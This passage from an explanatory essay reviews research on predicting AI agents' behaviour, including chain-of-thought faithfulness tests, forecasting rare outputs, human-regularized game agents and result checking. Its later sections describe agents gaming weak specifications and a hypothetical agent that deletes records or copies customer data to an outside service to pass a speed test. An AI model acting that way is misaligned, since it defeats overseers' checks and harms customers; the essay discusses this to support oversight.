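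The researchers also tested whether agents would get consistent results if their strategy stayed the same. They had three smaller agents write a plan for each task once and follow it in every run, and they removed the randomness from how the models chose their words. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.8% for one agent and from 15.2% to 16.9% for another, and stayed at about 22% for the third. An observer who had read the plan in advance still could not have relied on the outcome.

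In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests, one of customer service and one of general research, and compared the mix and order of actions across runs. If an agent's actions are search, read, search, read in one run and search, search, read, read in the next, the mix is the same but the order is different. The agents were much more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order. This fits the difference between predicting a strategy and predicting a move, but only loosely, because two quite different strategies can use the same mix of actions.

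Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. If that is right, repeated sampling will require more runs as agents improve, since each agent will have more strategies to discover.

Developers can sometimes estimate how common a rare behaviour is before they ever see it. A language model gives a probability to every possible output, so a developer can calculate how likely a prompt is to produce a particular sentence, even if the answer is one in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the riskiest of 10 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The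 exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

The researchers used this method to forecast how likely models were to give out dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of this across 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to show whether a behaviour is likely to become a problem, but not to determine how often it will occur.

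Like the 3/n limit, the method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. It also requires someone to specify the behaviour in advance, which is its main weakness for predicting strategies. OpenAI's researchers could have estimated how often their hide-and-seek agents would lock a ramp, but they could not have estimated how often the agents would ride on boxes before anyone had thought of that behaviour.

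### Reading transcripts

An agent's transcript is a good guide to its strategy only if it is legible and complete, and the agent actually used the reasoning in it. Suppose an agent finds which of 200 changes broke a program, and its transcript describes repeatedly halving the set of suspect changes. A reader would expect it to use the same method for the next fault. This prediction could be wrong if the reader misunderstood the agent's shorthand, or if the transcript left out a step, such as ignoring 150 changes that affected only the documentation. It could also be wrong if the agent recognised the faulty change from its name and wrote out the halving anyway.

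Reinforcement learning doesn't reward readable reasoning unless developers add a reward for it, as DeepSeek did for R1, which slightly reduced the model's performance. A reader could work out the compact notation GPT-6 Astra used in ARC-AGI-3 by watching the game, but such notation would be harder to work out if the agent's actions were harder to observe.

Researchers also disagree about what legibility means. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some define it by whether a person can follow the reasoning, and others by how well the reasoning helps a weaker model catch bad answers. A transcript can do well by the first definition and poorly by the second if every sentence makes sense but the text skips a step that only a stronger model could fill in. For example, a student can easily read a mathematician's "by symmetry, only one case remains" but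 can't use it to solve the next problem.

Researchers can test whether a model used its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In four-in-a-row, deleting parts of the reasoning often changed the move, so the text can matter. Researchers can also change the question and ask someone who has read the original transcript to predict the new answer. In the example of the 200 changes, the observer could rename the faulty change. An agent that used halving would still find it, while one that had relied on the name might not.

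Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test with a second language model as the reader. In one version, they planted a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The reader then had to judge from the reasoning whether removing the cue would change the answer. The researchers scored the reader by this formula:

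score = √(share of influenced answers it caught × share of uninfluenced answers it cleared)

A reader that correctly identified 49% of the influenced answers and 81% of the uninfluenced ones would score 63%. A reader that labeled every answer uninfluenced would score 0, even if cues rarely had any effect.

Hase and Potts then trained models to write reasoning that made the reader's predictions more accurate, partly by having each model rewrite its own misleading reasoning. The score rose by 35 points for planted cues. The reader's accuracy rose by only 2 points when the researchers changed the question more generally, for example by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". They chose these changed questions so that the reader and the model disagreed about the right answer, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. Still, the difference suggests that models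 can learn to report a particular kind of influence without their reasoning becoming much more useful for predicting what they would do in other cases.

Before this training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones. Asking for more reasoning helped less than the training did, but the improvement from training did not carry over to cues against an answer rather than for it.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used behaviour that had arisen naturally instead of planting cues. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that took two inputs named "max" and "min" and returned a random number. For inputs of 10 and 2, Gemma stated that the result would be from 2 to 9, when it was really from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". It had apparently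 guessed the range from the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

The researchers collected many such cases and had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each transcript and predict whether a proposed change would alter the behaviour. They also gave it three tools that describe activity inside the network. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions often included both the feature the researchers had changed and the resulting behaviour, but one tool explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where a link existed.

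Most of these tests used models that answered without reasoning first. Karvonen and colleagues tested reasoning models and still found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the visible reasoning. They also trained a model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers, and its predictions improved even on prompts from a new source.

The researchers point out that anyone who can run the model can try the changed prompt. A full investigation of one behaviour cost them one or two dollars. Reading is more useful when another run would be expensive or have lasting effects, and for deciding which changes are worth trying. There would be little reason to rename "max" and "min", for example, without first noticing that Gemma's mistake matched the names.

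### Forecasting from past results

A model's average score is of very little use for predicting whether it will solve a particular problem. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems, the best forecast from that number alone is an 80% chance of success on each, whether the problem is trivial or nearly impossible.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to do better by measuring what each question demands. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and how unusual the question is. Ratings run from 0, for no demand of that kind, to 5 or more. They also rated how hard the answer would be to guess.

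A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where its ability is only 2. Its extra ability on the third scale doesn't make up for the shortfall.

The researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models to forecast which questions the model would answer correctly. They then took pairs of questions, one that the model had got right and one that it had got wrong, and measured how often the predictor had given the first a higher chance of a correct answer. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time, and so would assigning the model's average score to every question.

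| Questions | Success ranked above failure | Average gap between forecast and actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 84% | 1 point |
| From new tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

The predictor kept much of its accuracy on unfamiliar material, while two others that used the text of the questions lost more. But its accuracy on new benchmarks fell more for reasoning models (5 to 11 points) than for other models (1 to 6 points). OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, solved 84% of the questions, and Zhou and colleagues note that they had too few very hard questions to find the limits of such models. Current models are much stronger, so the method would need harder questions to be equally useful for them.

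Rating the demands explicitly is probably better than relying on a person's sense of difficulty. In *Humanity's First Exam*, question categories that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, and did well on counting objects in pictures, where the models were weak.

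Similar methods now exist for agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks to train a predictor that estimates a task's difficulty from its description, before any agent attempts it. The data average only 1.2 attempts for each pairing of agent and task, so they can show which tasks are hard in general but not whether a particular agent succeeds on one reliably. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes a coding-task predictor that treats the language model and the software running it as separate factors. This separation is reasonable because the same model can behave very differently in different software, as Meta's Muse Spark did when it had a chance to cheat.

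An agent's own confidence is another source of forecasts. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. In recent models, these ratings matched the average success rate fairly well. The ratings had also become better at separating successes from failures on the customer-service test, but not on the general research test. A user could therefore rely on such an agent's estimate that it succeeds 80% of the time and still be unable to tell which tasks it failed.

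All of these predictors forecast whether an agent will succeed, not how. The same method could predict strategies if researchers labelled transcripts by strategy and trained a predictor on those labels. The brainteaser study suggests that this would work to some extent, because even the type of puzzle helped predict whether a model would use brute force. The harder problem is predicting new strategies. A predictor trained on labels might forecast that an agent will search exhaustively, but it could not forecast a strategy that nobody had labelled.

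### Keeping an agent close to human behaviour

Developers can also make an agent easier to predict by training it to act more like a person. Maia, the best-known example in chess, is a version of AlphaZero that learned from human games instead of self-play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduces Maia and reports that it predicts human moves much more accurately than conventional chess programs or an open copy of AlphaZero, and that its developers can tune it to players of a given skill. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a later version that accounts for both players' skill.

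Maia's most likely move matches the human one a little over half the time. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) notes that a chess player has more than 30 legal moves on average, so this is far better than guessing. But the approach is limited, because an agent that behaves exactly like a person is only as predictable as a person, and even a very good model of human chess misses nearly half of people's moves.

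Imitation also produces an agent weaker than the people it copies. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the version of Maia trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of Elo points weaker than those players. This is because the network only copies moves, without looking ahead as people do.

The researchers therefore added a small tree search of 50 simulations per move, using AlphaZero's rule for choosing what to try next but with Maia's probabilities as the prior. This made the program stronger and raised its accuracy at predicting the moves of 1900-rated players from 53.2% to 54.3%. When they gave Maia's probabilities less weight, accuracy fell to 52.4% because the search moved too far from what people would do. At some settings, the program won more than 90% of its games against the imitation model without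 search and still predicted human moves better.

For Diplomacy, in which all the players move at once, Jacob and colleagues used an explicit penalty. The agent maximises:

expected value − λ × distance from human behaviour

The distance measures how much the agent's probabilities differ from those of a network trained to imitate people, and λ (lambda) sets how much the difference matters. The best compromise between the two goals has a simple form:

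probability of an action ∝ human probability × e^(value / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Each action's probability is the value of the right-hand side for that action, divided by the sum of those values over all actions.

Suppose an agent can choose between two moves. People play the unusual one only once in 10,000 times, as Google estimated for move 37, but it is worth 0.1 more than the other on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. The table shows how λ affects the agent.

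| λ | Advantage multiplies the odds by | Chance of the unusual move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.005 | 485 million | More than 99.9% |

With λ at 0.1, an observer who always predicted the usual move would be right 99.97% of the time, but the agent would give up nearly all of the extra 0.1. With λ at 0.01, the agent would usually take the better move, and the same observer would be right only 31% of the time. The unusual move becomes more likely than the usual one once its advantage exceeds about 9.2 × λ. At a λ of 0.1, the required advantage is 0.92, nearly the difference between certain defeat and certain victory.

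Small changes in λ therefore have a large effect on rare moves. A developer who wanted to rule out surprises would have to accept that the agent would miss some very good moves. Jacob and colleagues prove that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the most an agent can lose this way is proportional to λ.

In Diplomacy, a little human influence made the agent stronger. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than the same search without the penalty and predicted people's orders better. Diplomacy has seven players who need one another's support, so an agent does better when it knows what the others are likely to do. With λ at 0.1, it predicted people's orders as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much, though a lower λ made it stronger. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning without the penalty matched only 29% and 38% of people's orders.

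In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same idea throughout the training of Diplodocus, the program that built mainly fleets when it played Germany. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six human players, so an even share of the points would have been 14.3%.

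| Player | Average share of points | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger human influence | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker human influence | 26% | 3 |
| DORA, trained by self-play with no human data | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but DORA was clearly much worse than either version of it. DORA did very well against copies of itself, so its poor result with people resembles the failure of the Hanabi programs with unfamiliar partners.

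Diplodocus could still surprise experts because its developers set λ very low when it chose its own moves. In training, the program assumed that players often stay close to human habits, but in the tournament its own λ was 0.0001 after the first turn. By the rule above, a one-in-10,000 action then needs an advantage of less than 0.001 to become the favourite. The program stayed fairly close to human play mostly because it considered only about 30 likely actions per turn, which came from a network whose training was influenced by human play. The low λ helped it win by letting it depart from the human habits it expected of others, but this also made its moves harder to predict.

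GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model works similarly, but it weakens each time developers replace the reference, as DeepSeek did. Suppose training reaches the best compromise before every replacement and the values of the actions stay the same. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by e^(value / λ), so ten rounds with λ at 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.01. In the example above, the unusual move would go from 0.03% after the first round to 69% after the tenth. Real training may stop well short of the best compromise, but the calculation shows how a penalty that looks strict in each round can still allow a large change overall.

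To make a language model's strategy predictable from human behaviour, developers would have to keep the original reference model and would need a good model of how people solve the task. Chess and Diplomacy have many thousands or millions of recorded human moves, but human text contains far more finished solutions than records of how people reached them.

### Checking the result instead

A mathematician doesn't need to know how a prover searches if a reliable checker accepts the finished proof. If a prover found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the checker accepted it, mathematicians could rely on it before anyone understood it. The same applies to any task where someone can write down everything that matters about the result and check it.

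Specifying everything that matters is harder than it looks, even for a program that sorts a list of numbers. A developer might require only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. So would a program that replaces every number with 0. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Together, the two requirements fully specify the output, so any program that meets them sorts correctly.

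The developer could then either prove that the program meets the specification, which would cover every possible list, or run tests. If the program passes a thousand tests on random lists, its failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%, by the same 3/n rule as before, and that figure applies only to lists like the ones tested. A program that fails whenever a list has more than a million entries could pass every test.

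Published tests often contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviews 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, and reports that the official answers to 16 of them were wrong or physically impossible. A model that reasoned correctly would have lost points on those questions, and reinforcement learning on those answers would have trained it to reason badly. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service test because earlier researchers had found mistakes in them. Without the faulty tasks, the agents looked more accurate and more predictable, since an agent that was confident and right was no longer scored as overconfident.

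An unclear specification can also make an agent look unreliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the instructions for many of their computer tasks left out something the automatic check required. They added these requirements to the instructions, without explaining how to do the task, and compared how often each agent succeeded in all three attempts.

| Agent | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Feedback and up to five retries |
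|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 63% |

In the last column, a simulated user told the agent what was wrong after each failure. Some behaviour that had looked unpredictable therefore came from agents choosing among several reasonable readings of a vague request. The remaining failures show that a clear specification doesn't guarantee success, though it makes failures easier to detect.

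The better an agent is at finding unexpected solutions, the more complete the specification has to be. A strong agent trained to pass the test might discover that an empty list passes, which a weak agent may never do. Developers can add hidden tests, as SpecBench does, but they still have to think of the requirement that each hidden test checks.

Many requirements also concern what an agent does while it works. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a database, and the test measures only how fast it answers queries. The agent could pass by deleting old records. The company could require that every record remain, but the agent might still copy customers' data to an outside service to process it faster, and inspecting the finished database would not reveal that. The company would need to restrict what the agent can do or record its actions, as well as check the result.

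A check also needs to run before any action that can't be undone. A proof checker can reject a bad proof before anyone relies on it, but a test that runs after an agent has emailed every customer comes too late. For such actions, a company can have the agent work on a copy of the system first and check the result there. This works only to the extent that the copy behaves like the original, and customers' replies are hard to simulate.
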